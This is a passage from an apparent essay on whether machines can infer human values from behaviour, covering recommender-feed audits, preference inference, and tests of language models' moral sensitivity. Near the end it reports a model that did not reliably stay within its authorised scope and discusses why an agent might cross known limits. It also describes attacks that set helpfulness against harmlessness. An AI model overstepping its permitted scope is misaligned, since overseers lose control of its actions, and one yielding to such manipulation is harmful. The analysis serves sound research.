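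A defender of Montemayor could point out that the machines relied on human attention. Researchers decided that notches and ice might matter, and hundreds of participants supplied the similarity judgements. This is a good reason to think that a machine needs to share people's concepts. But the machines received this help as data and instructions, so it isn't a reason to think that they need their own attention.

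Rane and colleagues' observer had to decide only whether a walker understood notches. It is less clear how an observer would do without a short list of possible explanations. Someone who crosses the road early may be avoiding a dog, wet paint or a former employer, and an observer has to think of an explanation before it can judge how likely it is.

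## Evidence from recommender systems in use

A social media company can record that someone stopped at a post, but it has to guess why. Its recommender system, the software that chooses what each person sees, acts on such guesses for millions of people a day. No other use of inferred preferences is nearly as large. The evidence comes from choices made by real people, unlike much of the evidence from mazes and simulated drivers. But nobody knows these people's true values, and the companies have their own aims.

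### How a platform ranks a feed

A typical platform removes illegal posts, picks a set of candidates, ranks them and adds advertisements, as *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* explains. To rank the candidates, the system predicts what the user will do with each one. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, report that in April 2023 Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of action. They included replying, retweeting, watching a video and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. The system then combines the predictions into a score:

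score = sum of (weight of each action × predicted chance of that action)

A company that runs a recommender system can check its predictions against what users go on to do, but it makes an assumption about what people want when it chooses how much weight to give each type of action. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) report in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* that a reply counted for up to 27 times as much as a like in Twitter's published code.

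Suppose a woman has a 20 per cent chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 0.5 per cent chance of replying to it. She has a 2 per cent chance of liking an insulting post about her political party and a 3 per cent chance of replying. If a like counts for 1 and a reply for 27, the photo scores about 0.34 and the insult 0.83. The insult ranks above the photo in her feed even though every prediction was accurate. Her record doesn't show that a reply is worth 27 likes to her, so the weight is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

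Viewing time needs a weight too. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post about the ranking code of X (formerly Twitter), reports that the code gives each second of predicted viewing a weight of 0.004 and a like a weight of 0.5. At those weights, 125 seconds of predicted viewing adds as much to a post's score as a like predicted with certainty, whether the viewer is interested or has left the phone unattended.

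### More use and less benefit

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, consider a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy and which treats longer sessions as a sign of success. They compare it to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after seeing that a guest has emptied it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may be hoping that the host will move the bowl away.

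In their model, each user has an impulsive side and a forward-looking side. If a post appeals to the impulsive side, the user goes on to the next one without deciding to. If it doesn't, the forward-looking side decides whether to stay. The forward-looking side also decides whether to open the app in the first place, and the researchers count only its preferences as the user's real ones. On average,

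benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

posts viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Here v is what a post is worth to the user while she is still interested, and W is what she could have gained by spending the time elsewhere. The chance that she is still interested after each post is q, and the chance that a post appeals to her impulsive side is p, which the researchers call moreishness.

Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.9. She stays interested for ten posts on average and gains 1 from each, after subtracting the value of her time. Every post after that leaves her 1 worse off, because she gets nothing from it and could be doing something else.

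| Moreishness (p) | Average posts viewed | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |

If p rises above about 0.91, a visit does the user more harm than good, and she stops opening the app. If a platform gradually made its posts harder to resist, her sessions would therefore lengthen to about 20 posts, and then she would stop visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this is why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

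Suppose the platform had instead found posts that kept her interested for 14 posts on average, with no moreishness. Her average session would again be 14 posts long, but it would be worth 14 to her instead of 6. We can't tell from the average length of her sessions which change the platform has made.

Moreish posts aren't always bad for the user. If v also rose by 0.4 times p, her benefit would rise from 10 to 11 as p went from 0 to 0.5, then fall as p increased further. So a rule against anything moreish would also be a mistake.

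This model doesn't measure how many people use social media this way, but it does show that a platform could make its users worse off by misreading them, even without greed. It also suggests that return visits are a better signal of how much a user benefits than the length of each visit, because the user's forward-looking side decides whether to open the app. This holds provided that the forward-looking side judges the app's value correctly. Even then, using return visits assumes that the forward-looking side is the one that counts, and a person who enjoys an unplanned evening of videos might disagree.

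### The inversion problem

In *The Inversion Problem*, the same three researchers and Jens Ludwig later argued more generally that many algorithms predict what people will do when their designers want to know something about people's minds, such as what they like (Kleinberg et al., 2023). They use the term "inversion" for working back from behaviour to the mental state behind it.

They compare the problem to sonar. A submarine commander can measure how long a sound takes to return, but to turn that time into a distance he has to know how fast sound travels in the surrounding water, which depends on temperature, pressure and salinity. He can't learn that speed by recording more echoes. Similarly, recording more clicks makes it easier to predict clicks, but inferring what people like from what they click requires a theory of what leads them to click.

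In a 2022 audit of Facebook, Agan and colleagues found that the feed in the United States ranked posts by friends of another race lower than posts by friends of the user's own race, even after accounting for the user's interest in the content. They found the same pattern between Hindus and Muslims in India. But when the researchers asked users which posts they wanted to see, users valued both groups of friends about equally.

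*The Inversion Problem* attributes the difference to automatic behaviour, since people scroll and click quickly and without much thought. Two further findings support this explanation. Facebook's tool for suggesting new friends, which people use more deliberately, did not show the same bias. In a laboratory version of a recommender, time pressure seemed to increase the bias. The laboratory result is the better evidence, because choosing a friend differs from reading a post in many ways besides speed.

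The problem also affects systems that learn from experts. Radiologists may make as many as 25 per cent more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning. A program trained to predict their diagnoses will also learn to reproduce those they made when tired, and its designers typically don't record how long each radiologist had been working.

The proposed remedies are fairly ordinary. Designers could compare quick actions, such as clicking, with slower ones, such as reading to the end, and be suspicious of posts that attract only the quick ones. They could also survey a small sample of users and apply what they learn to similar people. These methods rely on built-in psychological assumptions supplied by researchers, and don't require a machine with needs. *The Inversion Problem* acknowledges that formal techniques for combining psychology with machine learning mostly don't exist yet.

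### The audit of Twitter's feed

Milli and colleagues tested whether Twitter's ranking gave people what they said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 people in the United States who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order and said for each one whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

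The results below are in standard deviations, which measure how widely ratings vary within the chronological feed. If the ratings followed a bell curve, an effect of 0.47 would move a tweet from the 50th percentile of that feed's ratings to about the 68th.

| Measure | Engagement feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
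| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

Readers of the engagement feed felt more happiness, anger, sadness and anxiety. The researchers had expected the feed to leave people happier and less angry, because platforms test rankings partly on whether users come back.

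The last two results bear most directly on value learning. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the engagement feed. But users said they wanted its tweets only slightly more overall than those in a feed of the newest posts, and they wanted its political tweets less. For political tweets, then, engagement was a poor guide to what people would choose if asked, though it was of some use for tweets in general.

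Milli and colleagues also built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that the person most wanted to see. It contained less anger and less political hostility than the engagement feed, mostly because it had fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

Agan and colleagues found the opposite on Facebook, where asking people reduced the bias towards their own group. People may prefer their own race out of habit and disown that preference when they think about it, but they may still endorse preferring their own party. If so, getting people to reflect won't always produce the feed a designer wants, and the designer has to decide whether to overrule them.

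The audit's sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole, and rating twenty tweets in a row isn't much like scrolling. The third feed drew on only about twenty tweets, half of which Twitter had selected for engagement, so it may have contained few civil tweets from the other side.

### What a reply means

In their study of X, Epstein and colleagues looked at broader values, using a psychological questionnaire that covers 19, such as caring and tradition. They collected feeds from 715 American users in September and October 2024 and used a language model to label the values that each post expressed. They compared each user's ranking of the values with how often posts expressed them, and with how strongly the feed promoted them. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly, and −1 that one was the reverse of the other.

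Posts from accounts people followed matched their stated values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. Among these posts, the algorithm tended to promote those that fitted people's values less well (a correlation of −0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). In a second study, the mismatch disappeared for Republicans but not for Democrats.

The researchers think replies may explain this. People's likes and reposts correlated with their stated values, at between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlation was 0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats, which makes sense if people often reply to argue. Only 6.8 per cent of recorded actions were replies, but if each reply counted as much as 27 likes, and each repost as much as one or two, replies would have contributed between half and two thirds of the total weight.

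This explanation is plausible but unproven. The figures for individual actions come from only 149 participants, and Epstein and colleagues say researchers still need to test whether replies cause the mismatch.

The finding also complicates the advice to trust slower, more deliberate behaviour. *The Inversion Problem* suggests that commenting may be more deliberate than clicking. It probably is, but a person can deliberately write a long reply to someone she wishes she had never come across. To interpret the reply, a designer needs to know that people argue as well as praise, and a system needs to detect which a given reply is doing. This supports the critics' claim that a record of behaviour needs interpreting, but not the stronger claim that behaviour contains little information about values, because following, liking and reposting all reflected people's values reasonably well.

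### When the system changes its own evidence

A recommender system learns from behaviour that its earlier recommendations helped to produce. The simplest example is position bias in search results, which *The Inversion Problem* describes as a success story. People click more on results near the top, partly because they stop reading before reaching the others.

Suppose 80 per cent of searchers look at the first result and 20 per cent look at the fifth, and half of those who look at either one click on it. The first result gets clicks from 40 per cent of searchers and the fifth from 10 per cent, so a system that ranks by clicks alone would rate the first much higher and keep it there. Dividing each figure by the share of people who looked gives 50 per cent for both, which shows that they are equally good. Researchers used eye-tracking to measure where people look, and search engines improved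 once their designers corrected for it, without giving the search engines any attention of their own.

Changes in users' behaviour are harder to correct for. Users are more likely to follow accounts that appear in their feeds, so Twitter's ranking had probably shaped the chronological feeds that Milli and colleagues used for comparison. People who post may also learn to write the kinds of posts the ranking promotes. A study at a single point in time can't measure either effect.

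Tastes may also change. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that people form their preferences partly through interaction, including with the systems designed to learn them. They discuss a model by Carroll and colleagues in which the machine's actions can change a person's reward function.

Suppose a woman gets 3 units of enjoyment a month from gardening videos and 1 from political ones. A month of watching political videos would change her tastes, so that she then got 5 units a month from politics and 1 from gardening. Over a year, staying with gardening would bring her 36 units, while switching to politics would bring her 56, with 1 in the first month and 55 over the other eleven. A system that maximised her total enjoyment would therefore switch her to politics, and her later behaviour would seem to confirm that choice. Judged by her original tastes, however, she would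 have had the worse option all year.

Her behaviour can't settle which tastes should count. Carroll and colleagues consider a cautious rule, under which a machine may act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing, judged by every set of tastes the person might have. If doing nothing means leaving her with gardening, the rule forbids the switch. But doing nothing always satisfies the rule, and Kanwal and Tran object that a machine following it would often do nothing. They would instead limit how a system may influence people, for example by requiring that those people still endorse the outcome later. This limit wouldn't be enough by itself, because someone whose tastes the system has changed might well endorse the outcome.

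It isn't clear how much feeds change people's lasting tastes. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which altering what people saw changed the emotions they expressed. But Milli and colleagues cite a 2023 study that changed the ranking on Facebook and Instagram and found no significant effect on hostility between political groups over periods of up to three months. That study couldn't test what would happen if the ranking changed for everyone and people started writing different posts.

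### Asking people what they want

Asking users what they want does not fully avoid these problems, because survey answers are also behaviour and have their own errors. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that answers depend on the wording and order of questions, and on whether people are asked to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. For example, people judge a medical treatment more favourably when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even though the numbers are equivalent. Economists have often trusted choices over statements for reasons like these, although Sen and others have criticised this.

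Answers can also leave out the reason for a preference, as comparisons do. A participant who told Milli and colleagues that she didn't want "tweets like" a certain one may have disliked its author, subject or tone.

Still, two imperfect signals can be better than one if they go wrong in different ways. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) describes a workshop of 18 people from seven large platforms and several research institutions. They agreed that many platforms already train models to predict how users would answer survey questions about a post and use the predictions in ranking, and that this can make users more likely to keep coming back. Their agreement is useful evidence because they have seen the companies' experiments, though it is weaker evidence than the experiments would be.

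Platforms have far fewer survey answers than clicks, so engagement still dominates their rankings. But if a small number of answers can teach a system how to interpret a large number of clicks, platforms can correct many of its errors about what users value without giving it any deeper understanding. That understanding comes from the people who write the survey questions, so it is limited to the topics they thought to ask about.

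### Bad inference or a business choice

A company funded by advertising might correctly infer that the woman with the ten-post attention span would rather stop after ten posts, yet deliberately choose the more moreish posts because it sells more advertisements if she views nineteen. Her feed would look just like one from a well-meaning company that had mistaken her long sessions for enjoyment.

Audits such as those of Twitter and X can't distinguish these explanations, because they compare what a feed shows with what users say they want and don't reveal what the company knew. The company may never have tried to infer people's values, so an unsatisfying feed doesn't show that a machine couldn't have done so from the same records.

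Published code helps only a little. Twitter's code release left out key parameters and the data (NYU's CSMaP, *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*). X published new code in January 2026 (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*, 2026), but without the training data or the final model (Leibniz-HBI, *Code of X's Algorithm Published*). Even complete code would show only how much a reply counts, not whether the designers chose that weight because they thought replies were a sign of enjoyment or because replies keep people on the site.

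The two motives sometimes favour the same ranking. Milli and colleagues mention an experiment by Piccardi and colleagues in which moving hostile political posts down people's Twitter feeds did not reduce how much they liked and shared posts. A company's motive is easier to identify when a change makes users more satisfied but leads them to stay for less time. Companies run enough experiments to have found such changes, and their records would show whether they kept them.

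## Whether language models supply the missing interpretation

People write about their own and others' actions. They apologise for being late, explain why they left a party early, and argue about whether a friend should have lent the money. A language model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text that includes such writing, so its data contain interpretations of people's actions as well as the actions. The people who wrote those interpretations had the needs and attention that Montemayor says current AI lacks.

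Russell counts writing as behaviour. On his definition, a machine that learned values from text would have learned them from behaviour alone, and critics would be wrong to call that impossible. They would still be right that somebody had to interpret the acts, because the writers would have done it for the machine. If "behaviour" covers only acts such as walking and buying, the critics are right that the record is not enough, but a designer can answer them by adding writing to it. On either definition, the practical question is whether a machine can use people's explanations of other actions to interpret one that nobody has explained to it.

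Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies when a machine learns from text. Their observer knows everything a person would do, including everything she would say, and every reward function is still compatible with that behaviour. A woman who says she likes tea may like it, or she may dislike it and always say the opposite of what she thinks. The machine therefore needs a normative assumption, such as that people usually mean what they say. That assumption makes many sentences informative, though it fails for advertisements, flattery and some thank-you letters.

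Chatbots learn from more than predicting text. Millière (2025), in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, describes two later stages of training, in which developers first train the model on examples of instructions and suitable responses, and then use preference learning. Without these stages, a model may respond to a question by repeating it or, given the title of a manual on making anthrax, continue with real instructions. So predicting text may teach a model how people would judge an answer, but the later training strongly affects which answers it gives.

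### Telling a machine what you want

The philosopher Travis LaCroix argues in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022) that machines need language to serve people's values well. The paper starts from what economists call the principal–agent problem, which arises when one party acts on another's behalf. A homeowner wants the best price for her house, while her estate agent may want a quick sale. LaCroix argues that this conflict causes trouble only because the agent knows things she doesn't. With complete information, she could write a contract that made it worth his while to do exactly what she wanted.

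Trouble can also arise without any conflict. In one of LaCroix's examples, one player picks a number, another has to guess it, and both win if the guess is right. They want the same thing but will probably fail, because the second player doesn't know the number.

LaCroix concludes that aligning a machine with people's values is mainly a problem of communicating information, and that more complicated values need a richer means of communication. He argues that language is uniquely rich because people can combine familiar words into an unlimited number of new sentences and still understand them, so communicating complicated values requires language.

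LaCroix also argues that words convey values faster than acts do. A host might want to know which one of 16 ingredients a guest can't eat. If every dish contains eight of them, and the guest always refuses a dish that she can't eat, the host has to offer at least four dishes, whereas she could tell him in one sentence. If she can't recognise the ingredient by sight, she may eat it and fall ill before he finds out. LaCroix adds that when the stakes are high, nobody can wait for a machine to see enough examples of behaviour.

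LaCroix's argument about speed is convincing. His claim that language is strictly necessary is harder to defend, and he allows that language may only be a highly effective means of communication. Information is also not enough by itself, because the homeowner's contract has to include adequate incentives, as LaCroix acknowledges. Knowing everything about a machine wouldn't help her if it responded to no incentive she could offer.

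In 2022 LaCroix denied that language models already met his requirement. He argued that they learn only correlations between words, and that human readers supply the meaning. When someone asked the image generator DALL-E mini for a self-portrait, it produced pictures that looked like white men, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the program thought it was a white man. This is a good warning against reading too much into a program's output, but it doesn't show that a system built on correlations can't interpret people correctly. LaCroix's own argument is about conveying information. If the guest says she can't eat pine nuts and a machine then leaves out the pesto, which she never mentioned, the machine has received the information, whether or not we call it linguistic.

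### Norms from a children's comic

An early experiment used stories to teach a machine roughly what conduct is acceptable before it observed anyone. In *Learning Norms from Stories*, Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019) took their examples from *Goofus & Gallant*, an American comic strip in which Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus always behaves badly. They collected 1,387 sentences from strips published between 1995 and 2017, replaced the characters' names with pronouns, and trained several programs on half of the sentences.

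The best program was a version of BERT, an early language model. It correctly classified 90.8 per cent of the remaining sentences as proper or improper, compared with 61.4 per cent for BERT without this training and 81.8 per cent for 20 people. The right answer was whatever the strip's creators had given to Gallant, and the program had been trained on nearly 700 of their examples, so its higher score doesn't mean that it understood manners better than people did.

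Frazier and colleagues also tried their programs on science fiction summaries and on a 1928 handbook of plots for writers. They removed the handbook's racist and misogynistic plots, asked people to label the rest, and discarded those on which too many labellers disagreed, which left 555 of the original 1,462. They report that the model did adequately on new material without further training, but the test consisted of cases on which nearly everyone agreed.

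The study also takes "normative" to mean what society expects, and the researchers asked labellers to consider whether each action would be surprising. Someone who gives away most of her salary is doing something surprising, but it may be what she values most. A machine that learned only expectations would judge her values poorly, but it would still have a sensible starting point. For example, it could assume that people dislike theft unless somebody's behaviour gave it reason to revise that.

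### Asking people what they attend to

A language model can also ask people what was salient to them. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) object to methods that treat a person as a black box and try to guess her reward function. They define a value as a set of things that a person attends to when making a certain kind of choice and that matter to her for their own sake. They call each one an attentional policy.

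Someone choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend may check that it is open and that it is a good place for an intimate conversation. Only the second check reflects a value, because she cares about intimacy itself. The definition also makes vague words more precise. Two people may both say they value honesty, but one attends to the strength of her evidence and the other to how her words could mislead.

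Like Montemayor's account, this one connects what people value with what they attend to. But here the person does the attending, and the machine only has to ask her about it.

The researchers recruited 500 Americans, chosen to represent the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions a user might ask a chatbot. The first was about a Christian girl considering an abortion, the second about a parent whose ten-year-old refuses to do his homework, and the third about the weapons the rioters used on January 6th.

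GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, interviewed participants about what a chatbot should consider in its answer. If someone offered a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", it could ask what good the rule was meant to protect. It could also ask about a time they had lived by the value or somebody they admired for it. It then wrote a card listing what the participant attended to, and the participant could edit the card. The researchers report that 97 per cent of participants ended up with a card.

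To compare the cards, the researchers had GPT-4 write short stories in which a person moves from one value to another, then asked participants whether the person had become wiser. If most said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. Each arrow applied only in a particular context, such as advising someone in distress. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows.

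The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, a method developed for ranking web pages, which gives more weight to a judgment that one value is wiser than another if the other value is itself highly ranked. Suppose twelve people say that value A is wiser than value B, and four others say that value D is wiser than A. PageRank puts D first, even though A has more votes, because A's high rank also counts towards D's.

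On the abortion question, participants who had had or considered an abortion most often described a value called "Informed Autonomy". As the researchers added more people's judgements, this value rose to the top under PageRank but slipped slightly in a count of votes. The researchers think this suggests that the method can find expertise without anyone choosing the experts in advance. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one value and one question.

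Of the participants asked, 89.1 per cent felt well represented, and 89 per cent thought their value had ended up in a fair place on the graph. These figures are high for such divisive subjects, but people can be satisfied with an inaccurate description of themselves. Participants may not know what they attend to, and GPT-4 wrote the cards they endorsed. Ho and colleagues used memory tests to check what people said they had noticed in mazes. A similar check here would compare people's cards with their later choices.

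The arrows are harder to trust, because the researchers told GPT-4 to write stories that made each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom. They acknowledge that the model's biases could affect the results. A useful test would be to write equally persuasive stories in the opposite direction and see whether people rejected them.

Klingefjord and colleagues also tested whether values apply beyond the question that produced them. Participants endorsed values from other questions 38.3 per cent of the time and values from their own question 38.2 per cent of the time. However, a program had selected cards similar in meaning to each participant's own, which made this result more likely.

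In these interviews, the language model did some of the interpreting that critics consider necessary, since it had to tell slogans from values and come up with questions that led from one to the other. But the participants could correct it, and it didn't have to infer their values from their actions. The researchers had not yet trained a model on the graph, so the study doesn't show how well a machine would act on such values.

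### Finding the relevant facts

The people who write moral tests for language models usually do part of the interpreting in advance. They leave out irrelevant details, such as the weather or the furniture, so nearly everything in the case matters, and they describe the act as "stealing" or "lying". Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) tested models without this help in *Discerning What Matters*.

In the first experiment, six models and a group of lay people responded to 12 published cases. They listed the morally relevant features, weighed them, explained why they mattered, reached a judgement, and said what else they would want to know. Another 590 people compared pairs of responses. The second experiment used 12 new cases with moral language removed and irrelevant details added. Professional philosophers also responded, and 586 new judges compared the responses.

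The researchers scored the responses with a Bradley–Terry model. The scores imply the following chances that a judge would think a model identified the relevant features better than a lay person did.

| Model | Published cases | New cases with irrelevant details |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | No clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
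| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No clear difference | No clear difference |

No model did clearly worse than lay people on the published cases, but three did on the new ones. The human standard was fairly high, because the researchers picked the best of several lay responses to each case. The models were no worse than lay people at giving reasons for the features they found, so their main difficulty seems to have been finding the relevant features.

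But irrelevant details may explain only part of the drop. The published cases could have been in the models' training data, and the judges in the first experiment were mostly North American, while those in the second were mostly British. The philosophers also did no better than the lay people, either because their training gave them no advantage or because the judges couldn't recognise it.

### Adding distractions

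Members of the same research group later tested newer models and reached a more optimistic conclusion. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) reasoned that a model which understands a case should list the same relevant features even with irrelevant material added. They used 1,000 short cases written by GPT-5.4. In some versions, the case followed an unrelated conversation or an unrelated happy, sad or neutral story. Other versions included irrelevant details.

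The researchers measured how similar each model's lists were in meaning, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Lists for the same case, with and without distractions, averaged between 0.80 and 0.86, depending on the model, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists for two unrelated cases. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Grok 4.20 were the most stable of the eight models, and Nemotron 3 Super was the least. Under several of the distractions, a much smaller model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, scored about as low as it would have on unrelated cases, so the measure can detect failure.

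This is good evidence that current models aren't easily distracted, but it doesn't show that they find the right features. As the researchers point out, a model that gave the same generic list for every case would be perfectly stable. The study also had no human baseline.

If a man takes a ladder from his neighbour's shed, it should matter whether the neighbour once told him to borrow it whenever he liked, but not whether the ladder is made of aluminium. The test covers changes like the ladder's material but not changes like the neighbour's permission, so a model that always overlooked the permission would still get a high score.

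The cases may also have been easier than those in the 2025 study. To get clear examples, Kilov and colleagues favoured cases that scored highly on a dictionary of moral words, whereas the earlier researchers had removed such words. The distractions did often change how many features the models listed. Kilov and colleagues think this was mostly because the models divided the same points more or less finely, but they can't rule out changes in moral content that their measure missed.

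They describe their finding as contrary to that of *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), which puts unrelated stories before a dilemma and records which of two actions a model chooses. The dilemmas include easy ones, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run, and hard ones, such as whether to respect a relative's wish for assisted suicide. Both findings could be right, because after a sad story a model might list the same facts as before but weigh them differently when it had to choose.

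*MoReBench* (2025) takes a more direct approach, using marking criteria that people write for each case. A response gains credit for identifying the main considerations and conflicts, leaving out irrelevant factors, and making no unwarranted assumptions about people's motives. This would catch a model that always missed the neighbour's permission. But it takes far more work and depends on the markers being right about what is relevant.

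Listing the relevant facts in a written case is also easier than inferring what somebody meant but didn't say. In the 2025 study, Kilov and colleagues came closest to testing that kind of inference when they asked what further information would be useful. Gemini 1.5 Flash did better than lay people on that question, even though it was worse at finding the relevant features. A model that notices a gap can ask about it, which is often the best thing to do, but noticing the gap doesn't show that the model would fill it correctly by itself. A manager who writes "no rush" on the morning of a deadline may well mean the opposite. To test whether a model understands her, researchers could compare its interpretation and her colleagues' interpretations with what she later says she meant.

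### Looking inside the model

A model might get the right answer by responding to cue words instead of the facts. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, 2026) looked for signs of this inside 14 fairly small models. The models were shown 227 pairs of short phrases, with and without the word "morally". The two phrases in a pair differed in a moral standard, in another kind of norm such as etiquette, or only in a descriptive quality.

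Some internal patterns that seemed to represent moral content responded mostly to the word "morally", which supports the suspicion that models partly rely on cues. But Liga also studied attention heads, which carry information between different parts of a text. The models relied on certain heads even when the text included no request for a judgement. Removing these heads reduced the difference in how the models treated acceptable and unacceptable conduct by 37 to 39 per cent across 400 scenarios. Removing ten random heads reduced it by only 1 to 3 per cent.

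So these heads do more than react to a request for a moral opinion. The result doesn't show that they pick out the right facts, since a verb like "stole" could also separate many acceptable scenarios from unacceptable ones. The largest models may work differently from the small ones Liga tested.

### Whether good answers show understanding

Defenders of value learning can argue that language models have learned to share people's concepts, as Leike and colleagues hoped in 2018. These models often find the relevant facts in a moral case about as well as lay people do, even though nobody gave them a list of every fact that could matter. If they can do this for new cases, they have learned an important part of interpretive grasp from data.

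Montemayor would reply that matching people's answers is only extensional equivalence, because the models don't share the motives behind those answers. Millière instead argues that developers have trained models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but haven't given them a general way to resolve conflicts between these norms. An attacker can exploit this by setting one norm against another, for example by presenting a dangerous request as one that only an unhelpful assistant would refuse.

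Con artists and others manipulate people in this way too. Drawing on research in moral psychology, Millière argues that people resist it better than current models do because they can stop and think about which norm applies and how much weight it deserves. He calls the alignment of current models shallow because their training mostly reinforces safe responses to particular kinds of prompt. In his view, models that write out their reasoning still have this problem, and the reasoning may create new weaknesses.

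No test of a machine's answers could remove Montemayor's objection, because it would still apply to a machine that never made a mistake. Millière defines alignment by how a system behaves and takes no position on what it would mean for a model to have values. His objection would therefore no longer apply to a model that reliably resolved new conflicts between norms, including conflicts devised by skilled attackers.

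A good test would use cases written after the model was trained. In some, researchers would change a few words to alter one relevant fact, such as whether the neighbour had given permission. In others, they would rewrite most of the case but keep the relevant facts the same. Some cases would involve a conflict between norms, described by someone trying to mislead the model. People would take the same test. The researchers would have to report the scores for each kind of case separately, because a model that never changed its answer would get full marks for ignoring irrelevant changes and none for noticing relevant ones.

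If a model did as well as people on all of these, it would be hard to argue that it had learned only cue words. If it did well on familiar kinds of cases but failed when the wording or the conflict was new, the critics would have good evidence that its understanding was shallow. Liga's method could help settle unclear results. Researchers could look for a component that responds to the neighbour's permission however the case describes it, then remove it to see whether the model's judgement changes.

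### Knowing a limit and keeping to it

A successful attack doesn't always show a failure of interpretation. A chatbot that correctly explains why a request is dangerous, then carries it out anyway, has interpreted the request correctly. Kilov and colleagues accept that their test measures only how models reason about written cases, which doesn't show how the models would behave in practice.

A recent case shows why the distinction matters. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026).

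This could have happened for several reasons. The system may have taken the request as permission to change anything connected with the fault. It may have recognised the limit but crossed it because its training had rewarded finishing the job. Or the instruction may have been so unclear that sensible people would disagree about what it allowed. Better methods of inferring what people want would help in the first case but do little in the second, because the system already had the information it needed.

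A test that recorded only how often a model overstepped its instructions couldn't distinguish between these explanations. It also wouldn't show whether a person with the same instructions would have done better. A high rate would justify caution about using the model, but it would be weak evidence about whether the model understands people.

Researchers could learn more by showing the model its instructions and actions afterwards, in a separate session, and asking which actions were allowed. They would need to repeat this with the full history of the task, since a model might recognise a limit in a short description but lose track of it during hours of work. If the model approved actions that people considered forbidden, it would probably have misinterpreted its instructions. If it correctly identified them as forbidden even with the full history, its designers would have to work on making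 it follow limits it could already identify.
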